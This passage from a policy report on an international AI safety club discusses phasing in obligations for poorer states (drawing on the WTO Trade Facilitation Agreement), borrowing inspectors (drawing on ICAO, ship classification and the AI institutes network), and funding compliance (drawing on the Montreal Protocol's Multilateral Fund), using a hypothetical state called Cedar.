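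| | Alder | Birch | Cedar today | Cedar after approving a large data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Middle | High | Low | Low |
| Role | Developer and host | Deployer | Deployer | Host |
| Licenses developers and tests models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keeps chip records and checks customers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reports incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Birch could easily afford a testing laboratory, but other members have already tested everything it would test. Cedar's 600 chips would take about 13 years to reach the training threshold, so treating Cedar like Birch is safe for now.

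Then a foreign cloud company applies to build a data centre in Cedar with 40,000 chips, enough to cross the threshold in 72 days. If the host's duties began when the site opened, Cedar might have to write a law and train inspectors while its first customer was already training a model. The duties should therefore begin earlier, as they do under the revised nuclear protocol.

Cedar tells the club about the data centre project when the company applies for a power connection. The host's duties begin when Cedar grants the permit. During construction, Cedar passes rules on chip records and customer checks, and the club reviews the security plans. Suppliers ship the chips only after assessors confirm that the rules are working. If the duties were instead tied to fixed dates, Cedar could have two years to comply even if the data centre opened in one.

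Suppose an Alder company later rents the site for a frontier training run. Alder licenses the company and tests the model, while Cedar checks the licence and the security of the building, so Cedar does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous. If the customer came from a country that issued no recognised licences, the operator would have to refuse the job unless another member agreed to license the customer.

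Cedar could pay for its inspectors by charging the operator. An annual fee of $100 per chip would raise $4 million a year and add little to the operator's costs, since each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. But Cedar would be competing with its neighbours for the data centre and might waive the fee to win it, so the club would need to set a minimum fee for every host.

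## Phasing in obligations as capacity grows

Even a deployer state's light duties take time to meet. Cedar, the hypothetical poor country with 600 chips, could name an incident contact on the day it joined an AI safety club. It might need two years to pass a law, and longer to train people who can check how hospitals use AI. A phase-in would let Cedar join first and take on its obligations in stages.

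The most developed model is the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement (TFA), in force since February 2017. It lets each developing country set its own deadlines for customs measures, such as publishing import rules and processing documents before goods arrive. Most poor countries did not object to these aims but lacked the computers and trained staff to meet them. Many had already missed the fixed deadlines of the Uruguay Round agreements.

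### How the three categories work

The TFA's customs rules amount to 36 measures. Each developing country sorts them into three categories:

- **Category A:** the country carries out the measure at once, or within a year if it is an LDC.
- **Category B:** the country carries out the measure later, by a date it names.
- **Category C:** the country carries out the measure later, and only after receiving help to build the capacity.

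Under the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement*, a developing country does not have to implement a measure until it has the capacity to do so. Each country sorts the measures by when it can implement them, and no other member has to approve the sorting. Rich members had to implement every measure from the start.

A country could not leave its dates blank forever, though. For category C it had to go through four steps.

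| Step | Deadline for most developing countries | Deadline for LDCs |
|---|---|---|
| List the category C measures | February 2017 | February 2018 |
| Describe the help needed | February 2017 | February 2019 |
| Report arrangements with donors | February 2018 | February 2021 |
| Give definitive dates | August 2019 | August 2022 |

A country that missed the last deadline without asking for more time had to implement the measure within a year, so it gained little by not asking.

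The treaty also has an early warning system. A country that expects to miss a date must tell the committee of members at least 120 days ahead (90 for an LDC), giving its reasons and a new date. The first extension is automatic if it lasts no more than 18 months, or three years for an LDC. Longer or repeated extensions need approval from the committee, which must give requests "sympathetic consideration".

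If a measure turns out harder than expected, a country can move it from category B to category C by notifying the committee and describing the help it needs. An LDC needs approval if the move delays the measure by more than four years.

A country that cannot get an extension and still lacks the capacity for a category C measure can formally notify the committee. The committee then has 60 days to appoint five independent experts, who have 120 days to make a recommendation. Countries seem to prefer asking for more time. *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026), by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), lists 28 notifications that members sent in 2025 about extensions and four about moves between categories, but none asking for experts.

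While the experts work, other members cannot bring a WTO case against the country over that measure. For an LDC, this protection lasts until the committee decides, but no longer than 24 months after the committee first discusses the recommendation. Other members must also wait eight years after an LDC implements a category B or C measure before bringing a case about it, so a new customs office can make mistakes during that time without facing a case.

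An AI safety club would need to protect countries more strongly during the phase-in than the WTO does. A country with unfinished category C measures keeps all its ordinary trade rights at the WTO, but in a club it would need a certificate to buy chips and models. The club would therefore have to treat a state as certified while it kept to its schedule. Otherwise the state would have longer to prepare but would remain shut out in the meantime.

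### Results after nearly ten years

WTO members finished a review of the Trade Facilitation Agreement on 4 December 2026. According to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026), 162 of the 166 members have ratified it. The overall implementation rate rose from 71.6% at the end of 2021 to 89.6%, and the rate for least developed countries rose from 34.2% to 72.3%.

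Most of the remaining measures are in category C. Category A measures were due by February 2018. In December 2025 the WTO (2025) listed 78 category B measures due in 2026 and 2027, from 22 members, and 240 category C measures, from 54 members. (A measure counts once for each country that must carry it out.) Roughly a third of all category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation*.

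These rates are less informative than they seem because, according to UNCTAD, the WTO's database automatically records a measure as implemented once its date has passed, even if the country has formally told the WTO that it isn't. By June 2026, the committee had turned down extensions for 66 measures because the requests came late, according to the WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026). A country that requests an extension too late can therefore end up with a better record than one that asks in time.

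UNCTAD compared the database with its own tracking of reforms in 26 developing countries. In 77% of cases the country had done less than the database showed, and in 12% it had done more. These countries all use UNCTAD's tracking tool, so they may not be typical. A separate UN survey, in which respondents are asked for documents and other experts review their answers, found implementation rates of 58% in 2019 and 71% in 2025. Countries seem to be making progress, but less than the official rate suggests.

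Some of the finished work is also poor. UNCTAD sent an ordinary trade question to 124 of the enquiry points that the TFA requires, and only 39% answered. In February 2026 the WTO found that 41% of the 4,423 web links members had supplied appeared to be broken. An AI safety club should expect the same problems with its incident contacts. A dead address could be worse than none, because a government that sent a warning there would think someone had read it. The club could check that contacts respond by sending test messages at night and at weekends.

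Studies of the TFA's economic effects disagree. A UN study quoted by UNCTAD estimates that the agreement cut trade costs by 1.5 to 4%, and that world trade in farm and factory goods would be more than 9% lower without it. *Unwinding the Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Steinbach and Zurita, 2025) found that countries that had jointly implemented more of the agreement took less part in cross-border food supply chains. Three of the twelve articles were associated with more participation and five with less. The paper attributes the negative associations to the cost of implementing those articles. A single window, which lets traders submit all their border documents in one place, costs $4 million to $22 million upfront, according to North Dakota State University's summary of the study (NDSU, 2025).

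Both findings could be right, since a reform can be expensive at first and bring benefits later. But neither study tests whether the three categories helped. To test that, researchers would need a similar group of poor countries with the same customs rules but with fixed deadlines, and no such group exists.

### TRIPS and its moving deadline

The nearest comparison is TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It gave all least developed countries (LDCs) the same deadline to comply, January 2006. Few were ready, so WTO members moved the deadline to July 2013, then July 2021, then July 2034, which lengthened the transition from eleven years to more than 39. LDCs also have a separate exemption for medicines until 2033.

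Lack of capacity was only part of the reason LDCs got more time under TRIPS. Many governments and health campaigners thought that patents on medicines would harm poor countries, and training would not have changed their minds. TRIPS is therefore an imperfect test of fixed deadlines, but it does show a weakness of setting a single date for a whole group. When some LDCs were unready, all of them got the extension, including any that could have gone ahead. The TFA committee, by contrast, can give Togo more time for one measure without changing Rwanda's deadlines.

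Other negotiators have since copied the TFA's design. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, whose text more than 120 WTO members published in 2024, uses the same three categories for rules on foreign investment. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform* (2026) points out that two-thirds of the members of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group have joined it, even though the group is critical of agreements among only some WTO members. Flexible terms may have helped to attract them, but so may the hope of more investment.

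### A sample schedule for AI

Suppose Cedar joins an AI safety club in January 2028. Its schedule might look like this.

| Obligation | Category | Start | What Cedar needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an incident contact who answers at any hour | A | January 2028 | A few officials who take turns |
| Pass urgent warnings to hospitals, banks and other users | A | January 2028 | A list of who uses which model |
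| Announce planned large data centres and training runs | A | January 2028 | An instruction to the office that approves power connections |
| Protect other members' confidential reports | A | Before the first such report arrives | A secure computer and vetted staff |
| Collect and report serious incidents | B | January 2029 | A reporting rule for hospitals and banks |
| Order unsafe AI products off the market | B | January 2030 | A law and a regulator with power to use it |
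| Check how public bodies use AI | C | 12 months after help arrives, expected January 2031 | Three trained inspectors and money for their salaries |
| Test models in local languages | C | 12 months after help arrives, expected January 2032 | Shared tests and computing time |

Cedar would not choose the category for the first four, whereas the TFA lets a developing country put any measure in category C. The TFA can allow this because customs reform mostly benefits the country that carries it out, and a slow border hurts that country's own traders. This may be why 23 members have implemented 159 measures ahead of schedule, by an average of 20 months, and why 13 have carried out 41 category C measures with their own money.

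Some AI duties work the same way. If Cedar is slow to check the software in its clinics, its own patients suffer most, so its government has a reason to hurry. But suppose another member learns that someone in Cedar is running a stolen model, and it calls Cedar's government and gets no answer. The victims could be anywhere, and Cedar may have little to gain from preventing the harm. Duties of this kind cannot safely wait for a date that Cedar picks, but the most urgent ones are cheap.

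Nor could Cedar use category C to put off a compute host's duties if it approved a large data centre.

### Standards that change during the delay

An AI safety standard may be obsolete if a country adopts it five years late, whereas a customs single window is still useful after the same delay.

ChatGPT did not exist in December 2021. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published that April, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules later. A country that had promised in 2021 to copy the proposal by 2026 would now have a new law with no specific rules for the general-purpose models its hospitals use.

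A longer delay does not solve this problem. Suppose a state needs T months of work to meet the current standard, members revise the standard every R months, and each revision makes the state redo a share f of the work. If the revisions arrive steadily, the state catches up after

T / (1 − fT/R) months.

Suppose the work of meeting the requirements would take a state 24 months without revisions (T), and the requirements are revised every 12 months. If each revision undoes a tenth of the work, the state catches up in 30 months. Catching up takes 48 months if each revision undoes a quarter of the work, and ten years if it undoes 40%. At half or more, the state never catches up. Starting later changes none of this, because each revision would still undo the same share of the work.

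The club can do more by reducing f. It could require Cedar to use the club's current tests instead of writing a list of tests into Cedar's law. When the tests changed, Cedar would then need new software but not a new act of parliament. Cedar should also start with the parts that last, such as legal powers, working contacts and staff who can read a test report, and leave anything tied to a particular generation of models until shortly before it is due.

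Cedar would then have to meet whichever version of the obligation is in force when the date arrives, perhaps with a year's notice of any change. It would be agreeing to rules that nobody has written yet. A club that wanted such a promise should give Cedar a vote on the revisions, or at least a right to object to any that Cedar could not afford.

### Dates, events and help

A fixed date for an obligation to take effect is easy to check and lets a finance ministry plan its budget. But the date may come before the country has inspectors, or long after the danger has arisen.

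Tying a duty to an event, such as a permit for a large data centre, matches it more closely to the danger and suits duties that would be pointless before that event. But the event may leave too little time to pass a law, so Cedar would have to announce such a project early and wait for its chips.

Starting a poor country's obligations when help arrives is fairest to it, but the club needs to define when help counts as delivered. Otherwise a donor could hold a two-day workshop and say it had delivered the help. The WTO's *Mobilization of Assistance and Capacity Building* (2025) describes donors setting up trade information websites, which countries struggled to maintain once the project ended. An AI safety club could count help as delivered when three trained inspectors have been in their jobs for six months and their posts are funded for the next three years.

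The methods can also be combined. For example, Cedar's duty to check public bodies could start 12 months after help arrived. If help had not arrived by January 2031, a review that month would examine what was missing and who had failed to provide it.

### Stalling, absent donors and rich members' delays

Letting countries choose their own dates encourages them to stall, and some schedules under the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement are very long. One member had scheduled more than half of its commitments for dates between December 2036 and December 2050, according to an older profile in the WTO's database. By June 2026, 52 members had asked for more time on 386 measures, including 174 for which they had asked at least twice.

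A government that sets a distant date may be realistic about getting no help, rather than acting in bad faith. But an AI safety club should not wait until 2050. It could cap the delay at, say, three years for category B and six for category C, and allow longer extensions only after an outside review. It should never record a duty as done just because the date has passed. The club could also phase in some benefits, such as giving members confidential test results once they have a secure computer, but it should send safety warnings to everyone from the first day.

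A more serious weakness is that category C gives donors a veto they can use by doing nothing. Rich members agreed only to "facilitate" help on terms that both sides accept. If no donor comes forward, the poor country can wait indefinitely without anyone breaking the agreement.

This happens often. In 2025 the WTO surveyed the 97 members that had listed category C measures, and 54 answered. Eight years after the agreement took effect, they still had no assistance arrangement for 354 of their 688 measures, or 52%. Another 99 had an arrangement, and members had confirmed 50 as implemented. Members were not seeking help with the remaining 185, for unknown reasons. Seventeen of the 54 members had no active donor, and 13 of those 17 were French-speaking. A club that provided experts and guides mostly in English could easily repeat that pattern.

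The WTO has a small fund for countries that cannot find a donor. It spent about 890,000 Swiss francs in 2025, more than half of it on staff, and committed almost as much again to grants for the next two years. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility (TFAF) Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the fund had received no new contributions for four years and could no longer pay for new activities, and that countries might ask for more extensions as a result. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) records that several groups of developing countries raised concerns about the fund's future in October 2026. Aid in general is also shrinking. According to Global Policy Forum's *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow*, 26 of 34 donors cut their aid in 2025, with disproportionate cuts for LDCs.

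In AI, a donor might even prefer not to help. If one of its companies rented computing power in Cedar, the donor might be slow to train the site's inspectors. A club could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for the donors as well as for Cedar. If help had not arrived by then, the club would provide it or pay someone else to. Cedar would keep its certificate in the meantime. The ozone treaty similarly combined a grace period for developing countries with a fund.

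That last rule is safe only for some duties. Members can tolerate a few more years of unchecked software in Cedar's clinics, but not a data centre with 40,000 chips and no inspector. The chips would have to wait for an inspector, and Cedar would lose the project because someone else had failed to pay. Only reliable funding would prevent this loss, however category C is worded.

Poor countries can also point out that rich ones delay when it suits them. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI built into products such as toys and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards were late, so companies could not tell exactly how to comply.

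The Commission's original plan for the delay, from November 2025, resembled category C. The rules would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case that took too long. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. They did not postpone the main duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Applying duties to developers before users makes sense for a club too, since a delay at a frontier developer endangers more people than a delay at a user.

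The EU has thousands of officials and still needed another 16 months, so it is hard to call Cedar's request for time an excuse. But the EU could change the date by amending its own law, while Cedar would have to persuade a committee. A club could address this by exempting new members from each duty at least until it applied in the founders' own countries. It could also require a rich member that wanted a postponement to apply to the same committee 120 days in advance, giving its reasons and a new date.

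## Borrowing a regulator: outside monitoring and technical assistance

A phase-in could leave Cedar's new data centre empty while the country waited for someone to train its inspectors. Trager and colleagues propose a faster route called delegated monitoring, in which the International AI Organization (IAIO) would itself inspect firms for any state that asked. Cedar could use the IAIO's inspectors until it had enough of its own.

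They expect large industrial states such as the United States and China to build capable regulators, but think it would be "infeasible" for smaller or less developed states to create or maintain them. This view is probably too pessimistic about a deployer state, which could extend an existing agency. It is more convincing for a poor country with a 40,000-chip data centre, because the country would need people who can examine chip records and computer security.

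### Who inspects and who punishes

| Task | State with its own regulator | State that borrows one |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the law | The state | The state |
| Inspect firms | The state's agency | IAIO inspectors |
| Hold firms' confidential records | The state's agency | Mostly the IAIO |
| Fine a firm or stop its work | The state | The state |
| Certify the state | IAIO assessors | IAIO assessors, who partly judge their colleagues' work |

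The inspectors would ask Cedar's data centre for chip records, customer lists and security plans, then tell the government whether the operator had broken any rules. If the operator had rented chips to an unlicensed developer, only Cedar could fine it or close the site. Cedar would therefore still need a law that let the inspectors in and an official with the power to act on their reports. Trager and colleagues would not treat a state as fully compliant unless its enforcement was credibly connected to the monitoring.

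A state that borrowed inspectors would not have to build a technical agency, retrain it whenever the standards changed, or spend as much on protecting companies' secrets. But these savings may be small for a deployer state. In the invented budget for such a state, role-based duties had already cut the accession cost to $2 million a year, and only $0.6 million of that went on staff and information security. Even if the IAIO's service were free and replaced all of that spending, membership would leave the state $0.4 million a year worse off than before the club. The invented compute host could save far more, because it spent $36 million of its $80 million on staff, testing, inspections and information security.

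Outside inspectors may also be more credible. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its nuclear inspections to lift inspections, which people would trust less if the building's owner did them. But the IAIO would be certifying states whose firms its own staff had inspected, and its assessors might hesitate to report that their colleagues had missed something. Trager and colleagues would separate inspection and certification within the organisation. A club could also pay outsiders to repeat some of the inspections.

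### What passing an aviation audit is worth

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits governments' aviation laws and their ability to license crews, certify airlines and deal with safety problems. If a state cannot properly oversee part of its aviation industry, the auditors record a "significant safety concern". Each government still decides which foreign airlines to admit.

If a country fails the separate US assessment, its airlines can usually keep their existing US routes but cannot add new ones. Mexico failed in May 2021 and did not pass again until September 2023. The EU and the United Kingdom each keep a list of banned airlines.

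Kyrgyzstan's experience shows how little an ICAO clearance can help a country on such a list. In October 2006, the EU banned every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan. European experts had found that the country's aviation authority could not enforce international standards, and that most of the airlines they inspected had their main business in another country, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026).

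Ten years later, an ICAO audit found two significant safety concerns, one in crew licensing and one in aircraft operations. ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success* describes the help that followed. Between February 2017 and May 2019, ICAO organised 11 missions to the country, and 15 local inspectors received classroom and on-the-job training. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts, and training centres in France, Britain and Singapore offered free places. The government changed its aviation laws, gave the authority more money and let it hire more inspectors.

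The country's score in the two areas rose from 65% to 72%, and ICAO declared both concerns resolved. This was a modest improvement, but the project was also small. ICAO's regional staff spent 71 working days on it, not counting the donors' time.

The EU kept its ban even after another ICAO audit, in August 2024, gave Kyrgyzstan a preliminary score of about 86%. Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan receives high rating in ICAO audit* reports the score, which may not cover the same areas as the earlier figures. By late 2025 the aviation agency had doubled its staff in the main technical fields, with EU help. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) notes that the new aviation laws were not yet in force. The Commission would not send assessors until the agency had enough staff for the number of airlines it supervised.

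Kyrgyzstan then reassessed all its airlines and cut the number of active certificates from 21 to eight. A European team visited in March 2026, and the EU lifted the ban that June, seven years after ICAO had declared its concerns resolved. Flights still could not start, because each airline needed EU approval and suitable aircraft. The first two aircraft the country had ordered for flights to Germany were due in March 2027.

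The EU had good reasons for caution, since 21 airlines were evidently more than the agency could supervise properly. The EU also may not be to blame for the whole delay, because the two sides resumed contact only in 2023. But Nepal has waited even longer. It resolved a significant safety concern with international help in July 2017 (ICAO, 2017), yet its airlines were still under an EU ban in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) lists 16 countries with such bans, ten of which were LDCs at the time.

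Two cases are too few to establish how long access usually takes, but a similar delay would make joining an AI safety club a bad deal. The hypothetical compute host pays $80 million a year for membership and expects chips worth $120 million a year. If it had to wait seven years for the chips, it would spend $800 million over ten years and receive chips worth only $360 million.

A club could avoid this by requiring members either to accept its certificate or to tell a certified state within six months what else that state must do. Members that control chip exports would probably resist the first option. Under a rule like the second, Kyrgyzstan would at least have learned in 2019 what the EU wanted.

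Airlines also have some ways around a weak regulator. The EU bans all but two of Angola's airlines. A banned airline can still serve Europe by leasing an aircraft and crew from an airline that is not banned, in effect borrowing another country's regulator. A club could likewise let a software firm in an uncertified state sell its product through a company that a certified state supervises.

The exempt firms still need supervision. In April 2025, EU auditors found 16 problems at one of them, TAAG Angola Airlines, and concluded that Angola's regulator had not fully supervised it.

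### Private inspectors in shipping

The state whose flag a merchant ship flies must ensure that the ship meets international safety rules. Many flag states leave the inspections to private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, but remain legally responsible for the result. This lets a country with few marine engineers run a huge registry. Liberia, a least developed country, has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and a company in Virginia runs its registry. European port inspectors have long rated Liberia as a low-risk flag, but the EU bans every airline that Liberia certifies.

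A poor country can borrow a regulator that rich countries trust, as Liberia does for shipping. But shipowners pay Liberia fees that cover the cost, and officials can check a ship again whenever it enters a port. An AI club would have to create similar checks, for example by letting other members retest a model that borrowed inspectors had approved.

Private inspection also creates a conflict of interest, because shipowners normally choose and pay the society. An owner who faces an expensive repair can look for a more lenient society. The Italian society RINA had certified the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker that broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts held RINA liable, and the EU tightened its rules for classification societies. Spain had less success when it sued the American society that had certified the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank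 in 2002.

European port authorities publish how often they detain ships for faults that a classification society, a private ship inspector, should have caught. Most large societies do well on this measure, while some small ones do badly. This suggests that private inspection can work if others check it, but it doesn't show how much the inspectors' pay affects what they report.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made all three changes together, so it cannot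 show which mattered most, and a club that used private testers should probably adopt all three.

### The network of AI institutes

In 2026, the nearest equivalent to the IAIO's inspectors is a network of government institutes that study how to test AI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

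India is not a member, although it has its own institute and the network planned discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026. Kenya, the only African member, took part in a 2025 joint test of two open models in ten languages, including Swahili. Developing countries can contribute usefully to such tests because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

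The network improves testing methods but does not inspect firms for governments that lack inspectors. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026. The guide tells independent testers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and make their results comparable. France's institute separately advised testers with little money to identify the decision a test should inform, then start with cheap tests. Cedar's regulator could use both the guide and this advice if it had someone who could apply them.

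The US institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. That is normal for a government body, but it would worry a country that depended on the institute to inspect its firms.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three kinds of membership.

| Tier | Who could join | What they would get |
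|---|---|---|
| Core | States with an established institute or an equivalent body | Votes, leadership of working groups and all shared resources |
| Associate | States whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Places in working groups and some shared resources, but no vote |
| Observer | Other states, companies, universities and international bodies | Places in particular projects and some shared resources |

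The tiers would let a state take part before it could afford an institute. The proposal also suggests that regional institutes could represent several countries, and that joint funding could help members that lack resources take part in working groups. But the states with the least capacity would have the least say and the least access to information. Kenya, which had no formal institute when it joined, might qualify only as an associate. Some of this inequality is hard to avoid because full access requires strong cybersecurity, but a club could still give associates a vote on the duties that apply to them.

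### Training schemes

Several governments and UN bodies offer training or advice on AI. In November 2023 the United Kingdom, Canada and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in developing countries, starting in Africa. One of several goals was to help at least ten countries write sound AI rules. In 2024 China promised to hold ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, has helped dozens of governments assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI.

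None of these schemes amounts to a borrowed regulator. Counting workshops or assessments does not show whether an official can find a fault in a hospital's software. ICAO's scores before and after its project in Kyrgyzstan are a more useful measure. Trainers on an AI scheme could give officials a test report containing deliberate mistakes and count how many they find at the end of the course and a year later.

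A regulator's own records can be misleading. When EU assessors visited Armenia's aviation authority in September 2025, they found completed checklists for requirements that nobody had assessed. The authority had also used an aeroplane checklist to certify a helicopter company.

### Secrets, staff and dependence

International inspectors would have limited access. Trager and colleagues expect states with leading AI companies to regulate those companies themselves, because foreign inspectors would probably learn valuable secrets, such as training methods. The IAEA has a similar problem with secrecy when its members share intelligence. It restricts the material to a few staff, who must sign confidentiality agreements, and lets governments brief its director general privately. A state could also recommend an AI safety standard without giving the technical reason for it, but other states might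 then be less willing to adopt it.

This secrecy matters less to a deployer state, which can act on a warning about a model without knowing how the developer built it. The greater difficulty is that the IAIO's inspectors would gain most of their experience at less advanced firms, so they might be poorly prepared if a frontier developer rented Cedar's data centre. The developer's own state would still test the model, however.

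Training local staff has limits too, because private companies can hire them away. A club could pay inspectors extra to stay, or require them to work for the regulator for a few years after an expensive course. It would also have to keep training new people. Seven years after ICAO's project ended, the European Commission (2026) praised Kyrgyzstan's aviation agency for recruiting a new generation of inspectors but found that it still needed to improve its recurrent training.

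Borrowing inspectors avoids the wait but can leave a state dependent on them. If Cedar had no technical staff, it could not judge the inspectors' work. It could also lose its certificate if the IAIO ran short of money, raised its fees or withdrew after a quarrel with a powerful member. A regional regulator would give Cedar more control. Six small Eastern Caribbean states already share one civil aviation authority, which answers to their own governments. Cedar could also ask for several years' notice of any withdrawal and send its own officials on every inspection to learn the job.

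Borrowed inspectors cannot make up for a government that is unable or unwilling to act. In Armenia, it was unclear who could ground a dangerous aircraft if the head and deputy head of the aviation authority were both away. A foreign inspector who found a fault could not have stopped the flight. Cedar could avoid this problem by authorising a named official, with a deputy always on call, to shut down a data centre as soon as an inspector reported a serious danger. The operator could appeal afterwards. If Cedar's government repeatedly ignored such reports, the club would have to suspend its certificate.

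## Paying for compliance: the ozone fund and possible AI funds

Whether Cedar trains its own inspectors or borrows them, somebody has to pay their salaries. The closest precedent for a club that pays its poorer members' costs is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They limited trade with non-members, gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply, and later set up a Multilateral Fund to help those countries switch to other chemicals.

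### How the ozone treaty works

*Article 4* of the ozone treaty, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, required members to ban imports of CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) from non-members starting in January 1990, and later to stop exporting these chemicals to them. A poor country that stayed out could therefore lose its supply, much as a country outside an AI safety club could lose chips and models. But according to Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, a non-member could avoid these bans if it submitted data and the members accepted that it was meeting the treaty's schedule. An AI safety club could likewise exempt a country that met its standards but did not want to join.

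The treaty's Article 5 let a developing country delay its obligations for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. Eligibility therefore depended on how much a country contributed to the problem as well as how poor it was. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs. Rich countries moved their own deadline forward to 1996, which widened the gap to 14 years.

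*Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members, with money additional to other aid. Incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, compared with carrying on as before, minus any savings.

Suppose a factory that makes 200,000 refrigerators a year switches from a CFC to isobutane, which does not harm the ozone layer but is flammable. UNDP, the UN's development agency, helped a Bangladeshi company make a similar switch from a more recent chemical. The amounts below are invented.

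| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, including gas detectors | $1,500,000 |
| Patents and redesign | $100,000 |
| Retraining workers | $100,000 |
| Machines the factory would have replaced anyway | −$300,000 |
| More expensive parts, $1.00 per refrigerator for two years | $400,000 |
| Cheaper gas, $0.40 per refrigerator for two years | −$160,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$1,640,000** |

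The fund does not pay for foreign owners' shares, so if a company from a rich country owned a quarter of the factory, the grant would fall to $1,230,000. The example includes the cost of the parts and gas for only two years because *Annex VIII*, the treaty's list of eligible costs, covers recurring costs only for a transition period.

The word "agreed" leaves room for argument. The factory might deny that it had planned to replace its old machines, and nobody could prove otherwise. The annex also allows cut-off dates for compensating lost production capacity. Without them, a company could build a CFC plant in order to be paid for closing it.

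### Spending, control and results

By December 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by the treaty's expert panel. Countries had finished 87% of the projects. Rich members contribute according to the UN's scale for sharing its own costs, and none pays more than 22% of the total.

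Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's board. According to the Ozone Secretariat, if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a decision, such as spending that donors think wasteful or a condition that recipients think unfair.

In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat, which called the support "adequate", says only $360 million of it is new money and the rest is left over from earlier contributions. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the budget too small. According to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), the expert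 panel's latest estimate of what developing countries need is $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the budget covers only 41 to 57% of it.

The United States had argued that the previous budget was too high and that the board would probably approve little more than half of it, according to the campaign group EIA. About a third of that budget, $335 million, was left over, which gives the argument some support. But a country can also be slow to spend because it lacks the staff to prepare projects, and a smaller budget wouldn't fix that. TEAP's 2023 review found a related problem for countries that use very little of the HFCs that replaced many CFCs. The proposed limits on their first grants for cutting HFCs were close to what they received just to write the plan. An AI fund should therefore keep its application forms short.

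Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Almost all have also met their first targets for HFCs, which they added to the treaty in 2016 because these gases warm the climate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

There have been failures too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although the fund had already paid China to end production. Emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, are still well above what countries report. Researchers discovered both problems by measuring the air, without relying on government records. Nobody can detect an unlicensed training run that way, so an AI fund would depend more on inspectors and chip records.

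### Trade limits, money or cheap substitutes

Scholars disagree about why the treaty worked. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives much of the credit to the trade limits, which made it costly to stay out. The negotiators later disagreed about the limits' main purpose. Brack describes two aims, to bring more countries into the treaty and to stop production from moving to countries outside it.

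Other sources emphasise money. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, a law article, says members added the financial mechanism because developing countries were reluctant to ratify. India and China had objected to the cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. Members agreed to create the fund in June 1990, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But the trade limits were already in force by then, so the timing does not show how much each contributed to their decisions to join.

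A third explanation is that cutting CFCs was cheap compared with the harm CFCs did, particularly once chemical companies had developed substitutes. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty required it, which suggests they were acting largely in their own interest.

All three explanations fit the rule for joining a club. Substitutes lowered the accession cost (C), the fund provided support (S), and the trade limits raised the loss from staying out (P). Their importance probably varied by country. South Korea, which exported goods made with CFCs, is often cited as having joined because of the trade limits, while India had a large domestic market and could hold out for money. Substitutes mattered everywhere, because without them the $4.38 billion would have paid for much less.

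### Why AI costs are harder to fund
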